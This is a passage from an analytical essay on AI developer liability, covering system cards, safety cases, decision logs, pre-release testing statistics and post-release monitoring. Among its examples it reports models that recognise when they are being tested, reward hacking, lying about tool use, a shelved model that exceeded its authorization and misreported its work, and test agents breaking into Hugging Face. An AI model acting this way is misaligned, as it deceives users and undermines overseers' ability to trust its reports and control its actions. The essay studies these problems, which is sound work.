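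Another common defence, which social media companies rely on, is Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. Stan (2026) argues in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that AI companies have fewer defences than social media companies had. This is probably true of Section 230, because a developer's own model writes a chatbot's replies.

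The plaintiffs against Meta and YouTube had years of internal research and messages to show the jury. The families suing OpenAI have so far relied largely on chat logs, press reports and what the company has chosen to publish. Whether they can prove what OpenAI foresaw will depend on which records its staff kept.

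## What documentation records and what it leaves out

A developer that foresees a harm may try to prevent it or carry on regardless. A developer has harm-reduction intent if it aims to reduce harm, judged by what it did and recorded. Good intentions do not defeat a negligence claim, since a company that meant well but skipped an obvious test was still careless. But they do affect how much blame the company deserves, whether a jury adds punitive damages, and how far a regulator should trust the company afterwards.

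### Inferring intent from conduct

Any company can announce that it cares about safety. A company also has no single state of mind, because its chief executive may worry about harm while the manager who sets the release date worries about a rival. Courts have long had to decide what people running companies intended. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), the directors of an English company said they were borrowing money from the public to alter its buildings and expand the business, but they really wanted to pay pressing debts. Lord Justice Bowen held that a person's state of mind is a fact like any other, though very difficult to prove. People usually have to infer it from what someone did.

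One way to weigh a record is to ask how much more likely a careful developer is to leave it than an indifferent one. Suppose we initially think a developer is equally likely to be either. If 90% of careful developers and 80% of indifferent ones would publish a page about their commitment to safety, finding such a page raises the probability that the developer is careful from 50% to only 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. If 60% of careful developers but only 10% of indifferent ones would postpone a launch to fix a named fault, a record of such a delay raises it from 50% to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. These percentages are invented to illustrate why a costly action is better evidence than a statement.

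The date matters too, because nobody can tailor a record to an accident that hasn't happened yet. A record that describes a specific risk also shows that somebody looked for it. In the pharmacy case, the developer's best evidence would be an entry from before the launch saying that the model had recommended dangerous doses in response to 30 of 10,000 test questions and that the developer would delay the release until it had added a filter. A general warning that AI can make mistakes is weaker evidence, even though it also predates the injury, because almost every developer publishes one.

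OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra is better documented. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes SecureBio's check of the model for biological misuse. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. With the separate filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in one test, unlike earlier models. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused them all. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the change restored a second layer of protection. This is good evidence that OpenAI acted on a specific warning before release, but it doesn't show what the company would have done if the fix had taken three months.

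### Datasheets and model cards

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, borrowed an idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet giving its operating limits. It proposed that anyone who publishes a dataset explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what people should not use it for. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a similar document for trained models. It covers the model's intended uses, how the developer tested it, and its results for different groups of people, since a good average can hide a high error rate for one group. A card for the pharmacy's model could have given separate error rates for adults' and children's doses, the information the pharmacy most needed.

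Model cards suit engineers best. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) showed different versions of the cards to 10 experts and 20 analysts who used models at work without formal training in the field. One expert thought the standard card was fantastic for an engineer but wasn't sure what the engineer's client would need. Another said the cards were uninformative because they were so difficult to make. Crisan and colleagues also pointed out that readers depend on developers to report accurately, and that developers often leave out unintended uses and results for separate groups.

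*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) later compared ten model cards with what ethicists and regulators ask for, using a list of 43 ethical requirements drawn mostly from 26 sets of AI guidelines. Five of the cards came from a group that earlier studies had praised, and five were for the most popular models on Hugging Face. Together, the five praised cards touched on 13 of the 43 requirements, and the five cards for popular models touched on 11.

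All ten cards described the quality of the model's training or testing, and almost all explained its intended uses. One reported on audits. None of the cards discussed trade-offs, such as accuracy against fairness, though the guidelines often did.

The cards were weakest on what happens after a harm. Only one gave contact details for the people responsible for the model. None explained how to contest harmful behaviour or seek redress, how the developer would handle a liability claim, or how it would report harm to the people affected and the public. But all three earlier studies of model cards that Puhlfürß and colleagues reviewed had found licence terms or disclaimers limiting the developer's responsibility.

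Ten cards are a small sample. They describe models that anyone can download, some of them small, rather than the leading commercial chatbots. Developers may also describe a complaints procedure elsewhere. But someone harmed by one of these models usually couldn't find out from its card whom to contact.

### What goes into a system card

The leading developers now publish much longer reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs to more than 70 pages. It covers training data, harmful requests, users under 18, attempts to get round the safeguards, health questions, false statements, and whether the model obeys restrictions or deceives its users. It also includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. About 27 pages deal with how well people can monitor the model's behaviour, and less than one page deals with simulated conversations about mental health. Length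 is a poor measure of effort, but the families suing OpenAI would probably read the mental health section first.

Researchers read system cards for new behaviour, business customers for reasons to buy or refuse, and lawyers for admissions. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews the cards at length, remarks that many items have to be there "in case something goes wrong" but look exactly as one would expect, and he skips these where he can (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A pharmacist with an afternoon to choose a model doesn't know which items are safe to skip.

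### One card and one foreseeable harm

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for a ChatGPT update on 6 August, shows how much a reader can learn about a harm the company plainly foresaw, a bad reply to someone at risk of self-harm. OpenAI tested a model in the update, GPT-5.6 Sol, with software that simulated a distressed and difficult user through long conversations, and measured the share of the model's messages that complied with its safety policies.

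Sol did worse on self-harm than the model it replaced, and the difference was statistically significant. OpenAI also tested Sol with live users and saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm. It released the model and promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two results differed.

Few companies that cared only about appearances would volunteer such a result. The record dates from the day of release and concerns a specific risk. OpenAI had admitted in 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and the record shows that it had found a way to test such conversations.

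A reader cannot work out how often Sol gives real users a harmful reply. OpenAI warns that the test cases are deliberately hard and that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It ran its safety tests without the product's added safeguards, and at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use those. It also warns against comparing the scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, tests and grading methods change. These cautions are sensible, but together they mean that an outsider cannot track a risk from one card to the next.

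OpenAI's account of the live experiment does not give its size, which could determine whether the result is reassuring. Suppose the company tried the model on a million users for a week. At the rate it estimated in 2025, about 1,500 of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If the update doubled the rate of seriously harmful replies from 1 in 1,000 of these users to 2 in 1,000, the expected number of cases would rise from 1.5 to three. The chance of seeing exactly two would be 25% at the old rate and 22% at the new one, so that result would hardly help the company tell the models apart. With 100 million users, the expected numbers would be 150 and 300, and the difference would be easy to detect.

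The card also doesn't explain why OpenAI thought the worse result acceptable, who made that judgement, whether anyone objected, or how bad the score would have had to be to stop the release. When OpenAI released the sycophantic update of April 2025, it let a successful trial with users outweigh its expert testers' vague doubts. In August 2026 the warning was a measured result, but the live trial was also more relevant, because it checked for harmful replies rather than for what users liked. Even so, anyone who remembered the earlier mistake would want to know why OpenAI again gave more weight to the reassuring result.

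Outside tests can fill some of these gaps. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of models from several developers. It found that newer models responded much better to obvious crises but sometimes still struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide. Readers can use a common test like this to compare companies, which they can't do with each company's own card.

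A card may also describe something different from what customers use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, has a section on users under 18. The next day, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" and said it had failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The two assessments do not necessarily conflict, because a model can do well on a developer's test while the product built around it fails to protect teenagers.

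### How much developers disclose

The broadest measure of these practices is an annual score for large AI companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies one point for each of 100 items on which they disclosed enough information. Of these items, 34 cover the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards, including whether the company discloses incidents of misuse and how it protects whistleblowers.

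| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public sources | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies' own reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Companies' reports for seven, public sources for six | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored highest in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. They usually published test results, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a high test score might partly reflect answers the model had already seen.

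The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline because Wan and colleagues rewrote the list of items in 2025 and scored some companies for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives the same caution about the new criteria and reports that Meta dropped from 60 to 31. Some of the decline is real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used, but in 2025 it did not, even though it was among the three highest scorers.

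The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, which fits the idea that customers with bargaining power can insist on information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but gain little from a high one.

A company can score high on the index by disclosing a lot, even if its work is careless. The index is more useful for showing what information an injured person would be unable to find. For example, outsiders who don't know how many people ask a model about children's medicines cannot estimate how many get a dangerous answer.

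### Safety cases

A system card can contain a hundred results without an argument that connects them to the decision to release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators made offshore oil companies write them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, and the nuclear industry uses them too. Kierans and colleagues think that better catalogues of AI risks are making safety cases easier to apply to AI.

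Suppose the pharmacy's developer claims that its assistant will recommend a dangerous dose in no more than 1 in 100,000 conversations about children's medicines. The model alone does so in 30 of every 10,000. For the claim to hold, a filter must let through no more than 1 in 300 of those answers:

(30 ÷ 10,000) × (1 ÷ 300) = 1 ÷ 100,000

If tests show that the filter only cuts the rate of dangerous answers from 30 to 3 in 10,000, the risk is still 30 times too high, and anyone reading the safety case can see that the argument fails. A system card might report the same tests as a 90% reduction in dangerous answers. The safety case would also state its assumptions so that a reviewer could challenge them, for instance the assumption that parents' real questions resemble the test questions.

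The usual readers of a safety case are a regulator, an independent reviewer or the executives who approve the release. Its main weakness is that the people who write it know which conclusion they are supposed to reach. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave later called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they missed the danger that destroyed it. An AI company that has already announced a launch date would also be tempted to assume that its model is safe.

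### Risk registers and decision logs

The most useful records are usually those outsiders never see. A risk register lists the dangers a company has identified, how likely and severe each one is, what the company plans to do about it, and who has to do it by when. A decision log records what managers decided, on what evidence and over whose objections. Staff write both at the time for their own use, so they have less reason to make the company look good than they would in a public report.

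A decision log could settle several disputes over OpenAI. The staff who saw the alert of 27 June 2026 advised that there was no need to stop the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and a log might show what they knew at the time. It might also show whether anyone overruled the safety team about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, and why.

Many companies can share control of an AI agent, which makes such records harder to assemble. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia. They argue that logs can support a finding of liability only if the logs record who controlled each part of the work, what evidence that person had and when it was possible to step in. A company can have logs and still fail to comply with the law. A supervisor may see only an agent's final output, while another company holds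 the log of the step that went wrong.

Records also go out of date as engineers change the software. Detailed records raise a privacy problem, since the log needed to explain a medical agent's mistake may contain a patient's history. Jenkins and colleagues suggest storing records in layers, so that an investigator can see what is relevant without reading everything.

### When a warning becomes evidence

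A written warning can help or hurt a developer in court, depending on how the developer responds to it. For example, an engineer might note that a model gives adult doses when nobody states the patient's age. The note is evidence of care if the company then adds a filter, but if the company does nothing and a child is later hurt, the note shows that it knew about the problem.

The Ford Pinto was a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness, and its engineers knew of cheap fixes. In 1978, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*. The judge cut this to $3.5 million, which an appeals court upheld.

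OpenAI's published scores could also be used either against the company or in its defence. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares how the 15 August and 3 October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model handled difficult conversations. The score rose from 0.273 to 0.926 out of 1 on mental health, and from 0.507 to 0.976 on emotional reliance. These are large improvements, but a family whose relative died that September could cite the August scores. OpenAI could answer that the tests were new, and that it had acknowledged at the August launch that it was still working on better ones.

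American rules of evidence offer developers some protection. A plaintiff generally cannot use a later improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective or that its maker was careless, because companies might otherwise put off repairs. But many courts treat tests differently from repairs and would admit the test results. California, where most of the ChatGPT cases are, does not apply the rule to strict product liability claims.

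Fear of such evidence can lead companies to write less down. In his 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, Judge Amit Mehta said he was taken aback by how far the company went to avoid creating a paper trail. For years it had let employees' chats be deleted automatically after 24 hours, and it had trained staff to copy lawyers into sensitive messages. An AI developer can use the same methods to keep an engineer's doubts about a model out of court.

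Keeping no records also hurts the developer, because it then cannot prove that it was careful. A large developer may receive thousands of internal warnings before a release and can't act on all of them. After an accident, the plaintiff's lawyers will find the one that came true, and the developer's best protection is a record of why it set that warning aside. Under the Hand formula, it was reasonable not to make a fix that would have cost far more than the harm it was likely to prevent, and a note written at the time is much more convincing than an explanation prepared for trial.

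### Privilege, protected reporting and required records

One way to encourage candour is to keep the records secret. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers when the purpose is to get legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court extended this protection to employees who talk to the company's lawyers. It covers the communication but not the underlying facts, so a failed test result does not become secret because an engineer sent it to a lawyer. Some companies have asked courts for a broader privilege for honest self-criticism, with little success.

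Privilege is a poor remedy for opaque models, because injured people already struggle to get evidence. It also helps careful developers less than they might hope, because a company usually cannot show the jury the favorable parts of a privileged review and withhold the rest. If the company keeps the review secret, it cannot use it to prove its good intentions.

Protected reporting is more promising. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system in which American pilots and air traffic controllers describe their own mistakes. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise them for an inadvertent violation they report within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime. A 2005 law gives similar protection to the error analyses that hospitals send to approved safety organisations, but the patient's lawyers can still obtain the medical record. An AI version could protect an engineer's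 candid report and the company's later analysis of it, but leave test results and conversation logs available to the injured person.

Such schemes still rely on voluntary documentation. A duty to keep records would remove the advantage companies can gain by disclosing less than their competitors. Makers of aircraft software must document and trace it throughout its life, and Kierans and colleagues argue that this has reduced uncertainty about liability without stifling innovation. They want AI developers to record their risk trade-offs and the reasons for them. If the law required this, a missing entry would itself be evidence against the developer.

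People may fill in the forms and stop thinking. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that officials practised "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while following formal procedures. A short list of required entries would make this harder than a long one would. It might cover the tests the company ran, the serious warnings it received, who approved the release, and why that person thought the remaining risks acceptable. Combined with protection for employees' reports, such a list seems better than either privilege or the current mix of voluntary cards and private logs.

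A required log is useful only if nobody can rewrite it after an accident. Jenkins and colleagues mention cryptographic checks, which would address this with little effort. Each week the developer could compute a short code from the log and deposit it with an outside body. The code reveals nothing about the log's contents, but it would no longer match the log if anyone altered a word. A court could then be sure that an entry dated in March existed in March, but not that the engineer who wrote it was telling the truth.

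## What testing before release can show

A developer's test results are usually the most persuasive part of its records, because they show what the developer knew about its model before anyone used it. How much it knew depends on how it ran the tests, and a test that finds no problems often rules out less than people think.

### From a named harm to a decision

To evaluate the pharmacy's assistant, the developer might go through six steps:

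1. It names the harm precisely. "Medical errors" is too vague to count, but a pharmacist can check whether an answer exceeds the maximum safe dose for a child of a given age and weight.
2. It builds test cases. Pharmacists could write some, and others could come from real conversations. Some should misspell the drug or leave out the child's age, because parents do both.
3. It gets the model to show what it really does. Testers should use the same instructions and settings as the pharmacy's website, since the model may behave differently with others.
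4. It scores the answers. Developers often use another model as a grader and ask experts to check a sample.
5. It compares the score with a threshold, preferably one it fixed before seeing the results.
6. Someone decides whether to release the model, fix it, restrict it or drop it.

A score can mislead even if the questions are good. OpenAI advises evaluators to check for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a shortcut in the task or the scoring and gets credit without showing the behaviour being tested. They should also check for refusals, because a model that declines to answer may look incapable of something it could do if a user phrased the request differently.

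A developer may still release a model that crosses a risk threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development while it tested more safeguards, then released it in September with stronger controls. If a developer doesn't say in advance what it will do when a model crosses a threshold, the decision is left to whoever approves the release.

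### Capability tests, behaviour tests, red teams and staged release

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to get the most out of it. Testers checking whether a model can break into computer systems give it tools, time and repeated attempts. They often switch off its safeguards too, because a determined criminal might get past them. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried as hard as the criminal would.

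A behaviour test measures how often a model does something in given conditions. The pharmacy's developer needs this kind of test because its model can probably state the right dose for a child but may still sometimes state a wrong one, and the developer needs to know how often.

In red teaming, people or other models try to provoke failures. If a red team gets the assistant to recommend a dangerous dose, it has proved that this can happen and given the engineers an example to work on. But the result does not show how often parents will get such an answer, because the team chose the questions most likely to cause trouble. If a red team fails, it has shown only that those testers could not provoke a failure in the time they had. Testers found a general way around one model's safety rules in minutes, and took several hours to find one for a later generation.

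Staged release gives a model to a few customers before everyone else. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 this way because of security concerns, with approval customer by customer. Customers do things that no tester would think of, but the model can also harm them. The early customers also need to resemble the later ones, because a few approved businesses would reveal little about how a model responds to a lonely teenager. Someone also has to measure the harm, which OpenAI did not do when it tried its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small group and looked at whether they liked it.

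### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose the developer asks its model 1,000 questions about children's medicines, and pharmacists find no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that would still give a clean result one time in 20, we set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

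p ≈ 3/n

The last line holds because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). At 95% confidence, 1,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million conversations.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in a million conversations at that rate |
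|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

These rates are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower or zero. A clean test does rule out a high rate of dangerous answers. If the assistant gave a dangerous dose one time in 100, the chance of 1,000 clean answers would be about 1 in 23,000.

The rule also assumes that the test questions resemble what parents ask, that the trials are independent, and that the grader detects every failure. A grader that misses half the dangerous answers doubles the limit to 6/*n*. If the 1,000 questions are ten questions in 100 wordings each, and the model handles every wording of a question the same way, the developer has run only ten trials. Ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 26%.

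Repeating a test until a model passes also makes the pass weaker evidence of a low failure rate. A model that fails on 0.3% of questions has only a 5% chance of answering 1,000 questions without a failure. But if the developer tests ten versions with that same failure rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. A developer that wants credit for a clean test should therefore keep a record of the earlier versions that failed.

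### When a developer says its tests found nothing

A developer that says its tests found no failures should be able to say how many trials it ran, what it counted as a failure and who scored the results. Suppose parents have 10 million conversations a year with the model about children's medicines. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the developer cannot rule out 30,000 dangerous answers a year, and even after 300,000 such trials it cannot rule out 100 a year.

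Such a developer could hardly call an overdose unforeseeable, because its own test results were consistent with thousands of them. It may still have been careful. Under the Hand formula, that depends on whether further testing would have been worth the cost. A pharmacist who checked one answer a minute would need 5,000 hours to check 300,000 answers, which is a lot for a small firm. An automated grader could check them all for much less, with pharmacists reviewing the doubtful ones. For a model that millions of parents use, stopping at 1,000 answers would be hard to justify.

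If the developer told the pharmacy only that the model had "passed safety testing", the pharmacy could not have estimated how many dangerous answers to expect. A report of 1,000 trials with no dangerous answers would have let it make that estimate and decide to send questions about doses to a pharmacist.

### Replaying real conversations

Questions that testers write may not match what users ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI tries to make its tests closer to real use. The company takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes information that identifies the users, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and grader models count the known kinds. After release, OpenAI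 can repeat the count on real conversations to see how accurate its predictions were.

The researchers predicted rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. They revised the predictions after the model's release, but before they looked at the results from real use. Four examples, in cases per 100,000 replies, give an idea of how well the method worked:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Prediction for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
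|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content about self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

(In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search.)

The prediction about tools was very good, but emotional reliance turned out to be three times as common as predicted, and calculator hacking 21 times as common. Across all 20 categories, the method did no better than assuming that nothing would change, but it was more useful when rates did change. Over three releases, Williams and colleagues looked at types of forbidden content whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave, were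 correct in 7.

The usual tests can give a false alarm. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the share of unsafe replies to difficult prompts about self-harm rose from 5.1% to 7.2%, but the rate in real use barely changed. This partly supports OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to release GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm but no worse with live users. Hard tests are still necessary because they focus on the people in most danger, who may be too few to affect an average.

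A developer with figures like these can hardly claim it didn't know about the risk. At a rate of 3.7 per 100,000, a billion replies would include about 37,000 that broke OpenAI's rules on self-harm. Most of these may have hurt nobody, and the graders make mistakes. But the company has foreseen and quantified the harm, so in a lawsuit it would have to defend the rate it accepted.

The method cannot find very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. With 800 million conversations a week, it would happen about 80 times.

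New kinds of misbehaviour are even harder to find, because nobody has told the grader what to look for. With a sample of about 700,000 replies, Williams and colleagues could expect to notice a new kind only if it occurred at least 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. This threshold is nearly seven times the limit from the rule of three, mainly because they assumed that their audit would reliably detect a behaviour only after ten examples.

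### What a good score can hide

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, can make a model look more reliable than it is. If a benchmark asks each question once, in one wording, the score doesn't show whether the model would get the same question right again. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering any question correctly, and its errors are independent. It will score about 97%, but it has only a 74% chance of answering the same question correctly ten times in a row. A parent who asks about a medicine dose once, in her own words, may get a wrong answer.

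A model may also behave better in a test than in use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a leading model often considered that it might be in a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It labelled about 99–100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as real conversations.

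In 27% of runs in one group of tests for deceptive behaviour, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. Recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently during it, but it makes a good score harder to trust. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test ran. Its engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Once a developer knows that its model can recognise tests, it should no longer present a good score as a description of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

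Short tests can miss harm that builds up over a long conversation. In OpenAI's replays, the new model writes only one reply, and the earlier replies come from an older model. One reply might not reveal a tendency to lead teenagers gradually into despair, as Mathias Habib's family alleges ChatGPT did with him. OpenAI says that simulating several replies did not meaningfully improve its predictions in early experiments. But those predictions were about average rates, which a few very long conversations would hardly affect.

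Testing also misses new uses. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with file attachments and all traffic from businesses that reach OpenAI's models through an API. If a pharmacy ran an assistant through the API, a parent's conversation with it would not have been in their sample, even if thousands of parents used that assistant every day. Past conversations also cannot show what people will do with an ability that no earlier model had.

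AI agents are the hardest to test realistically, because they act on files, websites and other systems. If testers run an unreleased agent on live systems, they risk causing the harm they are trying to predict, as OpenAI did when its models broke into Hugging Face. Testers can instead have another model imitate those systems. In OpenAI's first attempt, a model that had to pick the real transcript from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitator the original records, the code and other help, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This worked for OpenAI's own programmers, whose code the company could copy, but it would be harder for a hospital's scheduling system.

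OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits each have weaknesses. Combining them helps if their weaknesses differ. A red team can look for rare disasters that a random sample misses, and replayed conversations can reveal common faults that nobody thought to test for.

### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. The model was less lazy than its predecessor, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. She also criticised how it reported its work to users. The Wall Street Journal wrote that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not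 always accurately disclose what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that it went beyond its instructions without checking with the user.

OpenAI cancelled the model despite commercial reasons to release it. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected the model to be a major improvement, particularly at handling tasks without human help, which many business customers pay for. OpenAI was also about to hold its annual conference for software developers, where it often introduces new products.

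Acting on a failed test is stronger evidence of care than passing one. Careful and careless developers alike release models that pass, so a release doesn't help us tell them apart. Developers also usually write their own tests. If careless developers write easier ones, their models will pass more often, and a pass reported without details could even count slightly against a company. But when a model fails, a developer that cares only about sales has a strong incentive to dismiss the result. By giving up an expected gain, OpenAI showed that at least one of its tests could change a decision.

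OpenAI's decision to delay was partly commercial good sense. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, and customers would have found out. OpenAI was also under scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in, so another incident would have been especially damaging. It already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the delay probably set it back by weeks rather than a generation of models. The evidence would be stronger if the danger had been mainly to people who were not customers, or if OpenAI had had nothing else to sell.

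The decision suggests that OpenAI took deception and unauthorised actions seriously, but it reveals little about how the company tests for wrong doses or for harm to teenagers. In August, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol despite a worse result on self-harm. There may be good reasons for treating the two models differently, such as the reassuring results from live users of Sol. But OpenAI has published no threshold for either harm, so an outsider cannot tell whether it applied a consistent standard.

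### Monitoring after release

Some failures are so rare that a developer can find them only after release. Drug makers have long had this problem. The maker of RotaShield, a vaccine for infants, withdrew it in 1999, about a year after American regulators approved it, because it sometimes caused a dangerous bowel obstruction. The best estimates put the risk at around one in 10,000. About 10,000 infants had received the vaccine in trials, too few to establish a risk that small. Doctors' reports revealed the risk after the launch.

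AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats monitoring during use and investigating incidents as parts of oversight, alongside audits before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also covers monitoring, incident response and disclosure, as well as safeguards during training. A developer that runs its own model handles every conversation on its servers, so it can notice problems much faster than a vaccine maker that depends on doctors' letters. However, if the model tells parents a wrong dose, they may never report it, and many would not know it was wrong.

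A few reports can show that a test result was too optimistic. Suppose a developer believed its model gave a dangerous dose in 1 of 100,000 conversations about children's medicines. Parents have 50,000 such conversations in the first week, so the developer should expect an average of 0.5 cases. Three reports arrive and prove correct. If the developer's figure were right, the chance of three or more cases would be about 1.4%. The true rate is almost certainly higher than the developer thought, and any unreported cases would mean it is higher still.

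At that point the developer should ask the model the parents' questions many times, count the dangerous answers and warn the pharmacy. It could also add a filter or restore an earlier version within a day, while it looks for the cause. A developer that kept selling the same model without doing any of this would be careless, even if its tests before release had been excellent.

American law may require a warning. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a seller can be liable for failing to warn customers after a sale if a reasonable seller would have done so. The main conditions are that:

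- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
- it can identify the people who need the warning, who are probably unaware of the risk;
- it can reach them, and they can act on the warning;
- the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Not every state accepts this rule, and the law rarely requires a seller to recall a product unless a regulator orders it to. But AI developers fit the rule's conditions well. A toaster company may not know who owns its toasters, but an AI developer has its customers' email addresses and can show them a warning on the screen. If courts treat a hosted model as a service, the ordinary duty of care supports the same conclusion, because the developer is still supplying answers every day.

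A company that publishes its model's weights cannot take back the copies people have downloaded. It can publish a warning and a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install the new version. It therefore has more reason to test thoroughly before it publishes the weights.

When a developer licenses its model to other businesses, how much it can see of the model's use depends on its contracts and privacy promises. The pharmacy may be the only company that hears from the girl's parents. Without an agreed way for the pharmacy to report the overdose, the developer may go on believing that its tests found nothing, while other pharmacies' customers put similar questions to the same model. The licence could require the pharmacy to pass on such reports within a day, and the developer to tell its other customers about confirmed faults, at very little cost.

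## How audits check a developer's claims

A developer that tests its own model chooses the questions, the pass mark and which results to publish. In an audit, someone other than the team that built the model makes at least some of those choices. The auditor decides which evidence to examine and compares the model, or the company's claims about it, with criteria the team did not write. In a good audit, the developer may correct factual errors but cannot change the conclusion.

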